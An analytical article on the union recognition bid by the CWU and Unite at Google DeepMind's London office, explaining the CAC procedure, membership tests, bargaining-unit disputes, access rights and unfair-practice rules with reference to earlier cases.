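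Verney's account of the agenda fits the law. The parties cannot agree on recognition until they know which workers it would cover. Working that out means going through job titles and teams, which HR staff usually know better than executives. But the employees also wanted to discuss who uses DeepMind's technology and for what, which HR staff were unlikely to have any authority over. The employees had some reason to expect executives, since DeepMind's senior leadership had answered the unions' letter in May, but the absence of executives from a single meeting is weak evidence of bad faith.

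During the meeting an employee read out a letter from colleagues who supported the unions. In it, they complained that management had treated them as "a problem handed off to HR". Several people with knowledge of the meeting told Khalili that HR representatives interrupted the reading twice.

The letter also accused Google of suppressing discussion among staff by shutting down or reconfiguring internal chat forums and preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union bid. HR had allegedly reprimanded people who tried to get round the restrictions. "The intention was to intimidate," said an employee who helped draft the letter. Verney replied in general terms that DeepMind would have "open dialogue with employees" and offered them other channels for their views.

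The unions could not have taken the allegations to the CAC in July, even if they are true, because Schedule A1 bans unfair practices only once the CAC has accepted an application. Other parts of the 1992 Act protect workers whom an employer punishes for union activity, but each worker must bring their own claim in an employment tribunal.

### From July to November

Chadfield said in July that he still hoped for an amicable agreement. He thought both sides would have to make concessions and complained that Google had offered none. He said the employees would ask the CAC to force recognition if the talks made no progress.

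More meetings followed, though it is not clear how many. Bot Mutiny, summarising WIRED's report on the application, mentions "a series of meetings" that gave staff the impression that the company was not taking their demands seriously. Chadfield told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to its HR and labour relations staff. Tom Hewett, another DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed" and had communicated openly with employees and the unions throughout.

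The two sides could well be describing the same meetings. If Google sent HR staff to each one, the company would regard that as taking part, and Chadfield would regard it as avoiding the discussion. Neither side has disclosed what Google proposed, perhaps a smaller bargaining unit or a ballot by agreement, which makes it harder to judge between their accounts. Hewett's mention of staff who oppose the union was new. In May, Google had spoken only of dialogue with employees in general. A company that expects a ballot has good reason to point out that some of its staff may vote no.

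The two current employees who spoke to Steinhorn in late 2026, however, thought management had been "timid" about opposing the union, especially after the former researcher Sofia Liguori publicly explained why she had resigned. Liguori also disclosed DeepMind's contract for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses in existing contracts. The two employees did say that management had at first argued that unions were undemocratic.

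This does not contradict Chadfield, because a company can avoid an open fight with its researchers, who are hard to replace, and still concede nothing in the formal talks.

The unions may also have been waiting for the October changes in the law. They applied less than two weeks after 30 October, when the CAC's current guidance took effect.

### What the unions filed

The CWU and Unite applied jointly on 12 November. WIRED saw the application and reported that it concerned roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles" at DeepMind. Steinhorn gives a figure of 1,200 for the whole London office. Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED gave no membership figures, although the CAC expects applicants to provide them.

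On the same day, the employees leading the campaign, who expected a ballot in the coming months, emailed all UK staff and urged them to vote. "We want a say in how AI is developed and deployed," they wrote. They also hope that UK staff at other AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will follow their example.

The employees still intend, if they win, to demand that Google withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. The CWU's press release of 20 May had omitted this demand.

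### What the application does and does not trigger

The application does not guarantee a ballot, although some of the coverage gives the impression that one is now certain. WIRED reported that the unions had asked the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to confirm that they had enough support to trigger one, and Steinhorn wrote of "the upcoming union election". But acceptance does not lead straight to a ballot, and the CAC can declare recognition without one if most of the bargaining unit are union members. In 2025/26, it recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases and held 11 ballots. Google could also agree to recognition in the meantime, or the unions could withdraw. A ballot at DeepMind is likely if fewer than half of the staff concerned have joined a union.

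Bot Mutiny also reports that about 1,000 staff "would qualify for union membership" if the effort succeeds, but they already qualify, as do colleagues outside the proposed unit. Recognition would decide whom the unions negotiate for. The unions need people to join before recognition, because the CAC's membership tests do not count supporters who wait for the result before joining.

### The May request or a new one

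Every application must be based on a valid request to the employer. The unions' letter of 5 May could still count as that request, since Schedule A1 sets no general deadline for applying after talks fail. But it counts only if the bargaining unit is the same as in May, or if Google agreed to the change.

The unit may not be the same as in May. A Google spokesperson described the May request as covering "Google DeepMind UK employees", while WIRED described the November unit as people in product-focused roles. These may be loose descriptions of the same group, as the unions were already talking about at least 1,000 staff in May. But the parties spent at least part of the talks defining whom the unions wanted to represent, and the unions may have changed their proposal as a result.

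If they changed it without Google's agreement, they had to send a new request and wait again. To apply on 12 November after a refusal or no answer, they would have had to get the new request to Google by 28 October. If Google had again offered to negotiate, they would have had to do so by 30 September, unless the parties agreed to end the talks early.

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Steinhorn mentions a second request, so the May letter is the more likely basis for the application. This is weak evidence, because the press could easily have missed a formal letter that repeated an earlier demand. The CAC will know which request the unions relied on, because they had to enclose it with their application. If they relied on the wrong one, the panel would have to reject the application, but the unions could then make a new request and apply again.

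### How the CAC decides on acceptance

The acceptance procedure in *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC's guidance, works as follows:

1. The unions send the CAC its application form with a copy of their request and any reply from the employer. CAC staff return an incomplete form for correction, but they reject an application that arrives without these documents.
2. The unions give the employer a copy of the application and everything submitted with it. For this reason an application would not normally name individual members.
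3. The CAC appoints a panel and sends the employer a response form. The employer has five working days to return it, along with the name, date of birth and job category of every worker who was in the proposed unit on the day the CAC received the application.
4. A case manager collects evidence on any disputed point. The panel usually decides on the papers, but it holds a hearing if they are not enough.
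5. The panel decides within ten working days of receiving the application. It can extend this period if it gives the parties its reasons.

If the CAC received the DeepMind application on 12 November and notified Google the same day, Google's response was due by 19 November and the panel's decision by 26 November.

Google can use its response to dispute the unions' membership figures or the validity of their request. It can also say that the proposed unit is unsuitable, but the panel will not decide that until it has accepted the application. Google cannot defeat the application at this stage by showing that most of its staff do not want a union.

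Supplying the list of workers is a new duty for employers. If an employer fails to do so, the CAC can order it to comply, and may declare the union recognised if the employer disobeys. The employer must also report anyone who later leaves the unit, but does not have to report anyone who joins. The unions never see the names. The CAC tells them only how many workers are on the list and which job categories it contains, and destroys the list when the case is over.

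Most of the other conditions, such as the unions' independence and the minimum of 21 workers, should be easy to meet. The two unions can also cite their joint petition and earlier joint application at Google UK as evidence that they will cooperate with each other.

### The 10% membership test

To reach 10%, the CWU and Unite need 100 members between them in a unit of 1,000 workers, or 120 in a unit of 1,200. A worker who belongs to both unions counts once.

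Hiring after the application does not raise this number. If Google had added 300 people to a unit of 1,000 in late November, the unions would still have needed 100 members rather than 130.

If the employer challenges the unions' figures, the panel orders a membership check. The unions give the case manager a list of their members in the unit, and the case manager compares it with the employer's list of workers. Suppose the unions list 200 members in a unit of 1,000 and the case manager finds 170 of them on Google's list. Membership is then 17%, and the unions pass. The other 30 may have left the company or work in a part of Google outside the proposed unit. Some may have given the union a different version of their name, which is one reason dates of birth are useful.

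The case manager reports the totals, without names, to the panel and both parties, who can comment before the panel decides. Google therefore does not learn from the check which of its employees are members. This matters at DeepMind, where several supporters have spoken to reporters only anonymously, one of them for fear of a backlash. If a union refuses to supply its list, the panel can draw an adverse inference, which could well be that the union has too few members.

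DeepMind's unions probably pass this test comfortably. About 300 London staff were reportedly seeking to join the CWU in April 2025, and the union said many more joined in the following year. If half of those 300 became members and stayed, they would make up 15% of a unit of 1,000 or 12.5% of one of 1,200, before counting Unite's members. But the unions have not published membership figures, and some of their members may work outside the proposed unit.

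### The test abolished in April 2026

Until 6 April 2026, panels applied a majority-support test. They looked at union membership and petitions, such as the one Unite the Union and the CWU ran at Google UK, and judged whether most workers in the proposed unit would be likely to favour recognition.

The test kept out applications that had little chance of success, which saved employers and the CAC some work. But a union had to show majority support before the procedure gave it any right to communicate with the staff. It often had to win over a majority twice, once for the petition and again in the ballot. Collecting hundreds of signatures without the employer's cooperation is hard in a company such as Google, where staff work in many teams and partly from home.

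Since April, a union has been able to proceed with 10% of the unit as members and try to win over the rest during the procedure. The unions at DeepMind therefore do not yet need to show what Bot Mutiny called "enough support among workers" beyond their own membership. They will still need a majority later, either of the unit as members or of the votes cast in a ballot.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations setting the membership requirement anywhere between 2% and 10%. At 2%, a union would need only 20 members in a unit of 1,000. The requirement was still 10% when the DeepMind unions applied.

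### Agreements with another union

The CAC cannot accept an application if another union already has a right to bargain for even one worker in the proposed unit. This applies even if the existing agreement does not cover pay, hours or holidays, and even if the union that signed it is not independent of the employer.

Boots, the pharmacy chain, relied on this rule for years. The Pharmacists' Defence Association Union asked the company for recognition in 2012. Boots then made an agreement with the Boots Pharmacists' Association, a staff body that was not independent. The agreement covered facilities for the association's officials and consultation arrangements, but not pay. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that this agreement still blocked the independent union's application. The pharmacists had to vote to end the association's recognition before the union could proceed, and the union won recognition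 only in 2019.

The April 2026 exception for agreements with non-independent unions could allow an independent union in the same position to carry on if it applied in time. The exception does not help if the employer made its agreement before the request arrived, so an employer that signs an agreement with a compliant staff association early enough can still keep an independent union out, at least until the workers vote to remove the association.

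This bar is unlikely to apply at DeepMind, which said in May that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union. Google's staff forum could trigger the bar only if it were a union with bargaining rights. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has since agreed to let the union Prospect recruit at its UK offices. Access alone does not give Prospect bargaining rights.

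### Competing applications

A rival union could cause more difficulty if it applied to represent even one of the same workers. If only one of the competing applications meets the 10% test, the CAC considers that one and rejects the others. If more than one meets it, the CAC must reject them all, because it has no power to choose between unions.

If the CWU and Unite had 400 members in a unit of 1,000, and a third union with 100 members there applied for the same unit, both applications would fail. Lowering the membership threshold to 2% would make this outcome easier to bring about, because a rival would need only 20 members in that unit. No third union is known to have applied to represent DeepMind's staff, and unions usually try to settle such conflicts among themselves.

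### The three-year bar

Once the CAC has accepted an application, the same union cannot make another for the same or substantially the same unit for three years, even if it then withdraws the first. A union that loses a recognition ballot also has to wait three years.

The CWU and Unite had already applied for recognition at Google UK in November 2025. The bar could affect their new application only if the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) had accepted the earlier one and the two units were substantially the same. In April 2026 the CAC's page on the earlier case still listed no acceptance decision. If the CAC refused that application, or the unions withdrew it before acceptance, the unions were free to apply again.

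The bar might apply if the CAC accepted the earlier application after April, depending on which workers that application covered. A unit made up mainly of DeepMind staff might be substantially the same as one of about 1,000 at DeepMind, but a unit of all 7,000 or so Google staff in the UK would hardly be. Google could raise the point in its response, and the CAC would decide it on the facts. On the available evidence, the earlier application is unlikely to stop the new one.

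The bar is a greater risk to the unions from now on. They can withdraw without penalty before the panel accepts the application, and if the panel refuses it, they can correct the fault and apply again. If the panel accepts it in December 2026 and the campaign then fails, they will have to wait until at least December 2029 to try again for the same staff. Abolishing the majority-support test has increased this risk for unions in general, because a union with few supporters can now have its application accepted and then lose the vote. The organisers at DeepMind would benefit from a realistic estimate of their support before the panel decides.

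### Whether the CAC has decided

It is not clear whether the CAC had decided by early December. Without an extension, the ten working days would have ended on 26 November, but Steinhorn's article of 1 December mentioned no decision. The CAC emails its decisions to the parties before posting them on its website, so a decision may not be public at first.

An extension is the more likely explanation, because the unions would have good reason to announce an acceptance, which would be the campaign's first formal success. If Google disputes the membership figures, the panel may need more time for the case manager to compare the lists and let both sides comment.

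The CAC is also busier than it was. It received 76 applications for recognition in the year to March 2026, all before the easier tests took effect. That was up from 63 the year before, and the average since the procedure began in 2000 is roughly 60 a year.

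## Which employees would be covered

If the CAC accepts the application, the next step is to settle which workers the unions would represent. The CWU and Unite have proposed a bargaining unit of about 1,000 people at DeepMind. Google can agree to that or argue for a different one, possibly its whole UK workforce. The choice of unit can decide the case, because the same number of union members is a smaller share of a larger unit.

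No membership figure is public, but suppose for illustration that the unions have 300 members, all at DeepMind. They would make up 30% of a unit of 1,000, well above the 10% the law requires, but only 4.3% of a unit of 7,000, where the application would fail before a ballot.

The boundary also determines who can vote in a ballot and whose pay the unions could negotiate afterwards. Neither side can reopen it later in the procedure.

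### The figures in circulation

Press reports use three headcounts, and each seems to count a different group. The last column applies the invented figure of 300 members.

| Headcount | Whom it seems to count | Members needed for 10% | Share if there are 300 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | DeepMind staff in "product-focused roles" | 100 | 30% |
| 1,200 | Everyone at DeepMind in London | 120 | 25% |
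| About 7,000 | All Google staff in the UK | 700 | 4.3% |

The lowest figure comes from WIRED's description of the application. It is close to the CWU's figure from May. The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026) reported that figure as over 1,000 workers in London. Steinhorn, however, wrote that the union would negotiate for all 1,200 DeepMind employees in London if it won, which assumes that the bargaining unit is the whole office. One or both figures may be approximate. If both are exact, the unions have left out about 200 people, perhaps managers, lawyers and HR staff, or researchers whose work is not tied to a product.

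"Product-focused" is hard to apply in a research laboratory, where an experiment may end up in a commercial model a year later. The phrase may be only a journalist's summary. The CAC expects an application to show clearly which job categories the unit includes and excludes, so the unions' own definition should be more precise.

The figure of 7,000 appears in reports by Reuters and in Good News For The UK's *Google UK signs agreement allowing Prospect union to access workplaces* (2026). It includes staff at Google's other UK businesses, where the CWU and Unite also have members from their earlier campaign. Those members would count towards the 10% only if the bargaining unit were wider than DeepMind.

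### Twenty working days to agree

Once the CAC accepts an application, the two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. The CAC must try to help them. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC can mediate, suggest that they go to Acas or leave them to negotiate directly. It can extend the period if it gives reasons, or end it early if it sees no reasonable prospect of agreement.

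Within five working days of the CAC accepting the application, Google would also have to give the unions information to use in the negotiations: the job categories in the proposed unit, the workplaces where those people work and the number in each category at each workplace. The unions will already know the total and the categories from the application stage, but not how the numbers break down. If Google failed to supply this information properly, the unions could ask the CAC to skip the negotiations and decide the unit itself.

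If the parties do not agree, the CAC has ten working days to decide. For example, if it had notified them on Monday 7 December 2026 that it had accepted an application, they would have until 7 January 2027 to agree, and the CAC would have until 21 January to decide.

Contested cases usually take longer than that. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2025) on The Climbing Academy, a small chain of climbing centres, came two months after the committee accepted the union's application. Its *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2025) on Evtec Aluminium, which makes castings in Coventry, came almost five months after acceptance.

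During this time, the panel asks both sides to comment in writing on each of the legal factors, and it will probably hold a hearing if their evidence conflicts. Hearings are generally public, though a panel can sit in private for confidential matters. A hearing on DeepMind could require Google to explain in public how it organises the division and who sets pay there.

### An appropriate unit, not the best one

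Schedule A1 requires the panel to consider above all whether the unit is compatible with effective management. In practice this means asking whether the employer could still run its business properly if it bargained with this group over pay, hours and holidays. The panel must also consider five other factors, but only so far as they do not conflict with effective management:

- what the employer and the union each want
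- any collective bargaining that already takes place, nationally or locally
- the aim of not splitting a business into small, fragmented units
- the characteristics of the workers in the unit and, where relevant, of the employer's other staff
- where the workers are based

The panel first considers the bargaining unit the union proposed. If that unit is appropriate, the panel must adopt it, even if another would suit the business better. The panel chooses a different unit only if it finds the union's inappropriate.

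The leading case on this point is a 2002 Court of Appeal judgment about Kwik-Fit, a chain of car repair centres. The Transport and General Workers' Union wanted recognition for the company's London staff, while Kwik-Fit argued for a national unit. The court upheld the CAC's choice of the London unit. Lord Justice Buxton said the test was set at "the comparatively modest level of appropriateness", rather than at the best possible outcome. CAC panels still quote this passage.

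Under the Schedule, the panel must take into account any other unit that the employer considers appropriate when it assesses the union's proposed unit. But Google would have to use its alternative to show what was wrong with a DeepMind unit. Showing that a company-wide unit was tidier would not be enough.

In 2017 the Court of Appeal considered what "small, fragmented" means. The GMB, a general union, had applied to represent warehouse workers at Lidl's distribution centre in Bridgend, who were about 1.2% of the supermarket's UK workforce. Lidl objected that the unit was too small. The court ruled against Lidl, holding that this factor is meant to prevent fragmentation, where an employer has to deal with several units side by side. A single small unit does not cause fragmentation if the company has no other collective bargaining.

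The Climbing Academy's case shows how far a panel will go in applying these principles. The company had five sites, two of them in Glasgow, and fewer than 55 full-time-equivalent employees. The GMB asked for a unit covering only Glasgow and said openly that its membership was strong there. The company replied that one board set pay, staffing and safety policy for every site, and that separate bargaining would force it to run as two businesses.

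The panel chose the Glasgow unit. It accepted that bargaining would take up management time, but thought this would be true wherever the union won recognition, and that Parliament must have expected it. The company could still seek the same terms for all its sites in negotiations. If a business of that size can manage with a separate unit, Google will find it difficult to argue that it lacks the resources.

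### A separate unit for DeepMind, or all of Google UK

The case for a separate unit is that DeepMind already looks like one. It has its own chief executive, and its staff do specialised work, mostly in one city. Its researchers have had their own contract, which included a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years, whereas Google cut jobs across its UK business in 2023, which suggests that the two workforces are managed differently. Google's spokesperson also referred to "Google DeepMind UK employees" as a group in May.

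The factor about fragmentation should also help the unions. Google UK had no recognised union in May, so a DeepMind bargaining unit would be the only one in the company, just as the warehouse unit was the only one at Lidl.

Google's best reply would be that a separate DeepMind bargaining unit would make it set pay in two different ways. DeepMind staff probably have the same legal employer as Google's other UK staff. If they also share pay bands, holiday rules and a performance review system, Google would have to negotiate those terms for about one employee in seven while setting them itself for the rest. An engineer who moved from DeepMind to another Google team could also leave the bargaining unit while doing much the same job. This argument would be stronger if staff often move between teams and the teams build many products together.

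Google could add that the unions themselves treated its UK staff as a single workforce in their petition of 2024.

It might also cite its recent access agreement with Prospect, which *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) describes as covering employees across the UK. The agreement is weak support for a company-wide unit because it does not provide for bargaining.

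The decided cases favour the unions on this argument. The Climbing Academy also had central management and identical terms at every site, but it lost. To do better, Google would need detailed evidence that a DeepMind bargaining unit would disrupt how it runs the business, for instance because staff constantly move in and out of the division.

Google may not want to argue for a bargaining unit of 7,000 people. If the unions turned out to have 700 members across the UK, the wider unit would give them a chance to bargain for the whole company. Google also has good reason to keep any negotiations within one division.

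### Where the line runs inside DeepMind

A dispute over which DeepMind employees belong in the unit is more likely to cause the unions trouble. Unite lost an argument of this kind at Evtec in July 2025. It had asked for a unit of operatives, technicians, forklift drivers and maintenance workers, and attached a list of excluded roles that it described as "not exhaustive". At the hearing it explained that the unit included several roles the definition seemed to leave out.

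The panel found that the two sides could not tell from the wording who was in the unit. This made the unit incompatible with effective management, even under the modest test from Kwik-Fit. The panel then chose its own unit, covering everyone who worked directly in production or in a supporting role. This added about 17 people whom Unite had wanted to leave out.

A unit defined only as "product-focused roles" would face the same objection. Google could ask whether it included a safety researcher who tests Gemini before its release, or a scientist whose work on proteins has no product yet. The Evtec panel also disliked artificial distinctions between people doing similar jobs side by side. The CAC will let a union clarify its definition during the case, but not change the substance of the unit.

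A unit of all DeepMind staff in London, with a short list of exceptions, would be easier to defend. It would also raise the question of whether to include managers. In a laboratory, a senior researcher may lead a team and assess its members while still spending most of the week on research.

The CWU has been arguing about managers in another recognition case, at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. The union's technology branch, UTAW, proposed a bargaining unit of all the foundation's UK staff, whose formal employer is Safeguard Global, a company that employs people on behalf of other organisations. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), Safeguard wanted to exclude managers, legal counsel and HR associates because they might have a conflict of interest in collective bargaining.

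The union replied that managers are subject to the same terms as everyone else and should have a say in them. It also said that Safeguard had misunderstood how the foundation sets employment conditions. UTAW applied to the CAC on 6 August 2026. Two weeks later the CAC confirmed that the union had enough members, but the two sides still disagreed about the exclusions. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November.

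One panel's decision does not bind another, but if Google tried to remove team leaders from the unit, the CWU could cite a ruling for UTAW as a recent example. Google could likewise cite a ruling for Safeguard.

A panel would probably look at managers' powers rather than their titles. The Evtec decision included shift managers because they had no say over pay and dealt only with minor disciplinary matters. By that standard, a DeepMind researcher who supervises two colleagues could be in the unit, while a director who sets salaries probably could not. The CWU has not always wanted managers included, and left them out of the unit it proposed at the Apple shop in Cambridge.

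Unions usually win disputes over the bargaining unit. In the year to March 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee decided the unit in 13 cases, up from eight the year before, and adopted the union's proposal in nine of the 13. The sample is small and excludes the larger number of cases in which the parties agreed. Some unions will have compromised to reach those agreements. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the committee starts with the union's proposal and decides only whether it is good enough.

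### The second membership test

If the final unit differs from the one in the application, the CAC must check that the application is still valid, whether the CAC chose the new unit or the parties agreed on it. The unions' members must make up at least 10% of the new unit, and the rules on existing agreements, competing applications and repeat applications also apply to it.

The employer has five working days to provide a new list of workers, and the CAC then checks membership as it did at the acceptance stage.

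Suppose the CAC accepts the DeepMind application in December 2026, and the panel decides in February 2027 that only a unit of all 7,000 Google staff is appropriate. If the unions have 300 members in the company, they are 400 short of the 700 they need, and the application ends. They could apply for the wider unit as soon as they had 700 members. But they could not apply again for the original DeepMind unit until December 2029, because the CAC had already accepted an application for it.

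This is a severe penalty for defining the unit wrongly. In principle it should not influence the panel, which must choose the unit before applying the membership test. However, when the Climbing Academy panel considered the GMB's views, it observed that the union was "understandably reluctant" to widen the unit, since its application would then probably be rejected.

A smaller change would not threaten the DeepMind application but could still affect whether the unions need a ballot. If they had 520 members in a unit of 1,000, they would have a majority, and the CAC could normally declare recognition without a ballot. If the panel added 200 people, none of them members, membership would fall to 43% and the unions would have to win a vote.

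The unions could avoid the second test by agreeing with Google on the unit they first proposed. They could also accept a different unit once they were sure it would pass. Google does not have to share its estimate of their membership, but they know their own figures and by this stage will also have Google's headcounts.

### Hiring after the application

An employer can also enlarge a unit without moving its boundary, by hiring more people. The best-known dispute about this was at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry, where the GMB applied for recognition in 2023. The union believed about 1,400 people worked there, while Amazon put the number at about 2,700.

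The GMB then claimed about 800 members, which would have been 57% of the smaller workforce but only 30% of the larger one. It accused Amazon of hiring more than 1,000 extra workers to defeat the application, while Amazon said it recruited regularly to meet customer demand. The union withdrew before the CAC had accepted the application, so it was free to apply again.

It did so in March 2024, and this time the case went to a ballot. In July, 49.5% of those who voted supported recognition, and the GMB lost by 28 votes out of roughly 2,600.

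Parliament has since limited the effect of hiring. The CAC now uses the workforce as it stood on the "application day", the day it received the application. It does not count anyone who joins the unit after that day when it applies the 10% test, repeats that test for a changed unit, or checks whether most of the workers are union members. Later recruits cannot vote in the ballot either. Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, a guide by a law firm that acts for unions, says this should make it harder for employers to dilute a union's membership by recruiting.

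The freeze covers the DeepMind case because the CAC applies it to applications received from 30 October 2026, and the unions applied on 12 November. If Google hired 500 people into the proposed unit before a ballot, none of them could vote, although the unions, if recognised, would negotiate for them too.

At Amazon, the same rule would have kept anyone hired between March and July 2024 out of the vote. The margin was only 28 votes, so this might have changed the result, though nobody can know how those workers voted. It is less clear that a freeze would have saved the 2023 application, because it would not have excluded workers who started before the CAC received it.

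That gap remains, because the union's request always gives the employer some warning of an application. Google had more than six months between the unions' letter and their application. There is no evidence that it used the time to enlarge the unit, and hiring AI researchers to resist a union would be much more expensive than hiring warehouse workers to do so.

People can still leave during the freeze, so the number of eligible workers can only fall. This could hurt the unions if their supporters are more likely than others to resign, as Sofia Liguori did over military contracts. The CAC ignores anyone who joined the company after 12 November, so the unions would have to replace any members who leave with people who were already working in the unit on that date.

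## Union access to staff and the limits on campaigning

Once the CAC accepts the application, the CWU and Unite can ask to meet staff in Google's offices and online during working time, which would give them a chance to recruit people who were already in the unit on 12 November.

Britain also has a new general right of access, which independent unions can use whether or not they have applied for recognition. It is easy to confuse with access during a recognition case, partly because both sets of rules date from 30 October 2026. *30th October 2026* (McDonald, 2026) lists trade union rights among that day's main changes for employers.

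### Access during a recognition case

Before the rules changed on 30 October, a union gained access to staff only at the ballot stage, and the employer could address them for months before that. The unions at DeepMind applied after the change, so they can seek access once their application is accepted.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Draft Code of Practice* (2026) explains how access should work. The UK government (2026) laid this revised code before Parliament on 6 July and expected it to come into force in October, if both Houses approved it. The code creates no legal obligations of its own, but the CAC must take it into account where relevant. The right to seek access and the deadlines come from Schedule A1.

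The unions have five working days after acceptance to request access, and then about 15 more to negotiate the terms with Google. If the two sides fail to agree, the CAC normally has ten working days to decide. If it had notified the parties on Monday 7 December 2026 that it had accepted the application, the unions would have to make their request by 14 December.

The negotiations on the bargaining unit follow the same timetable, so the unions could gain access before anyone knows exactly who is in the unit. The department suggests either writing an agreement that allows for a change of unit or waiting until the unit is settled. The CWU and Unite would probably prefer to start early, because they would lose a lot of recruiting time by waiting if a dispute over the unit lasted as long as Evtec's.

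Any terms the CAC sets must give the union reasonable access to workers to explain its application and seek their support. The CAC can refuse access altogether, but the department expects this to be exceptional, partly because Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of association.

The unions can also ask the CAC to appoint a "suitable independent person" to post their material to workers' homes without giving the unions the addresses. The unions must apply within the same five working days and pay the costs. This could be worthwhile for reaching staff on parental or sick leave, who might miss every meeting.

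### Meetings, messages and privacy

Under the draft code, the employer should allow one union meeting of at least 45 minutes for every five working days of access. As many workers as practicable should be able to attend, usually during normal working hours and on full pay. The government kept this frequency after consulting on it, according to Hill Dickinson's *Trade unions* (2026).

Access normally lasts until the ballot closes. If it lasted eight weeks, the CWU and Unite could hold eight meetings between them, because a joint application does not normally double the time. If Google held ten large meetings to argue against recognition, the unions could reasonably ask for two more.

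The unions could also offer "surgeries", where a worker meets a union representative for 15 minutes, alone or with one or two colleagues. If there are no surgeries, the larger meetings should last at least an hour.

The department recommends a mix of physical and digital access for staff who often work from home. The benchmark is how the employer usually communicates with staff. Google would not have to give union officials access to its computer systems, but someone in HR, for example, should post the unions' material on the intranet within two working days of a request.

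Google could refuse to post material that was unlawful, threatening or defamatory, or that would put it in breach of its own legal obligations. It should not refuse material just because it disagrees with it, even about the facts. Under that guidance, it could block a leaflet containing classified details of a military contract but not one that only criticised the contract.

Employees who represent the union should be able to use internal email if the company tolerates other personal use. Even if it does not, they can reasonably use email once management has used it to argue against recognition. This is relevant to the staff's complaint in July about restrictions on internal discussion. If management campaigned by email after acceptance, it would find it hard to justify stopping union representatives from using email too.

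Managers should stay away from union meetings unless the union invites them. The employer should not eavesdrop, in person or online, and should not normally question people about what happened. These protections matter at DeepMind because most of the organisers have stayed anonymous. But an online meeting might well run on Google's own software, and the draft code does not stop employers from monitoring their systems for ordinary business purposes. The unions would be wise to agree with Google in advance what data it may keep, or to use another company's software.

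An employer must not punish workers for attending a meeting, or offer them unreasonable inducements to stay away, such as letting them go home early. If either side breaks the access terms, the other can complain to the CAC, which can order the side at fault to put things right. If Google disobeyed such an order, the CAC could declare the unions recognised, provided the bargaining unit was settled. If the unions disobeyed an order, they could lose the case.

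### The general right of access

The general right lets unions enter workplaces, physically or digitally, to meet, represent, recruit or organise workers, or to support collective bargaining. Littler's *UK Government Publishes Details of Trade Union Rights of Access to Workplaces* describes it as a way into companies where unions have had no presence. Irwin Mitchell's *Trade union right to access workplaces* notes that the draft rules published in spring 2026 contain a presumption in favour of access even where no staff belong to the union.

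Once the employer has responded to a request, the two sides have 25 working days to negotiate, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Trade union access*. If they fail to agree, the dispute can go to the CAC. Stan reports that employers who keep refusing access face fines of up to £500,000. Chapman (2026) explains in *Employment Rights Act preparing for change* that the size of a fine should depend on whether the breach was serious or deliberate.

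The CWU plans to use the right widely. A few days before it took effect, the union's general secretary, Dave Ward, wrote to branches inviting them to send information on "target companies" to a central address. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU’S APPROACH TO NEW ACCESS RIGHTS* (2026) reproduces the letter.

The CWU and Unite might not be able to rely on the general right of access at Google. Under the spring draft, an employer could reasonably refuse general access if a union had already started the statutory recognition process, or if a different union had a statutory access agreement. Google could try to refuse on both grounds, citing the unions' own application and Prospect's agreement. Neither ground would entitle Google to refuse access under the recognition procedure, which is legally separate.

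### Google's agreement with Prospect

Prospect announced its agreement with Google on Monday 2 November 2026, the first working day after the new right took effect. The union can speak to Google's UK staff in person and online, and hold sessions on the benefits of membership at offices including King's Cross in London. Prospect made a similar agreement with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 people.

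A Google spokesperson told Kelly that the company had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and that it was for "Google UK's employees". If Google UK employs DeepMind's staff, as seems likely, Prospect can try to recruit them too.

The agreement does not grant recognition, so Prospect cannot use it to negotiate pay. Prospect hopes to sign up enough members to seek recognition later, so that it can have a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Google said the agreement would preserve the "respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on". It had used much the same language when it turned down the CWU and Unite in May.

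An employer that refuses access risks a large fine and gains little, because the CAC can impose terms anyway. Access would also commit Google to far less than recognition would. The company's willingness to deal with Prospect therefore does not show that it prefers that union.

### If Google recognised Prospect

Google could go further and recognise Prospect voluntarily, if Prospect agreed. This would be legal however few members Prospect had, but there is no report that either plans to do it.

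If Google recognised Prospect for 50 engineers at DeepMind before the CAC accepted the application from the CWU and Unite, the rule that Boots relied on would block that application, even if the two unions had hundreds of members in the unit. The exception introduced in April would not apply, because Prospect is independent.

The CWU and Unite could start again with a unit that left out the 50 engineers. Google could then object that a second bargaining unit would fragment its workforce. That argument would be stronger if Google were already bargaining with Prospect.

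An agreement signed after acceptance would be less of a threat, but it could still end the case if the final bargaining unit differed from the one the unions proposed, because the CAC would then have to check again for existing agreements.

### What neither side may do

Once the CAC has accepted an application, Schedule A1 forbids both the employer and the union to try to influence the outcome by unfair practices. These are:

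- dismissing or disciplining a worker, treating one badly in some other way, or threatening to do so
- offering a worker money or benefits to vote a particular way or not to vote
- offering money or benefits that depend only on whether the CAC declares the union recognised
- coercing a worker to reveal whether or how they will vote, or have voted
- putting undue influence on a worker

The same list of unfair practices applies to both sides, but an employer has more opportunity to commit them because it controls jobs and pay. For example, an employer would commit an unfair practice by threatening a union supporter with a lower performance rating. A union could break the rules by promising every worker £100 if it won recognition, but it could lawfully promise to seek a £1,000 pay rise, because that money would depend on later negotiations.

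Undue influence is the vaguest item on the list. It covers violence and intimidating messages on social media, but the department warns that it may also cover improving pay or conditions during a case, if the employer does so outside the usual review period and has no other pressing reason. Google could safely complete a normal annual pay review, but a special rise for DeepMind staff shortly before a ballot would be much harder to defend.

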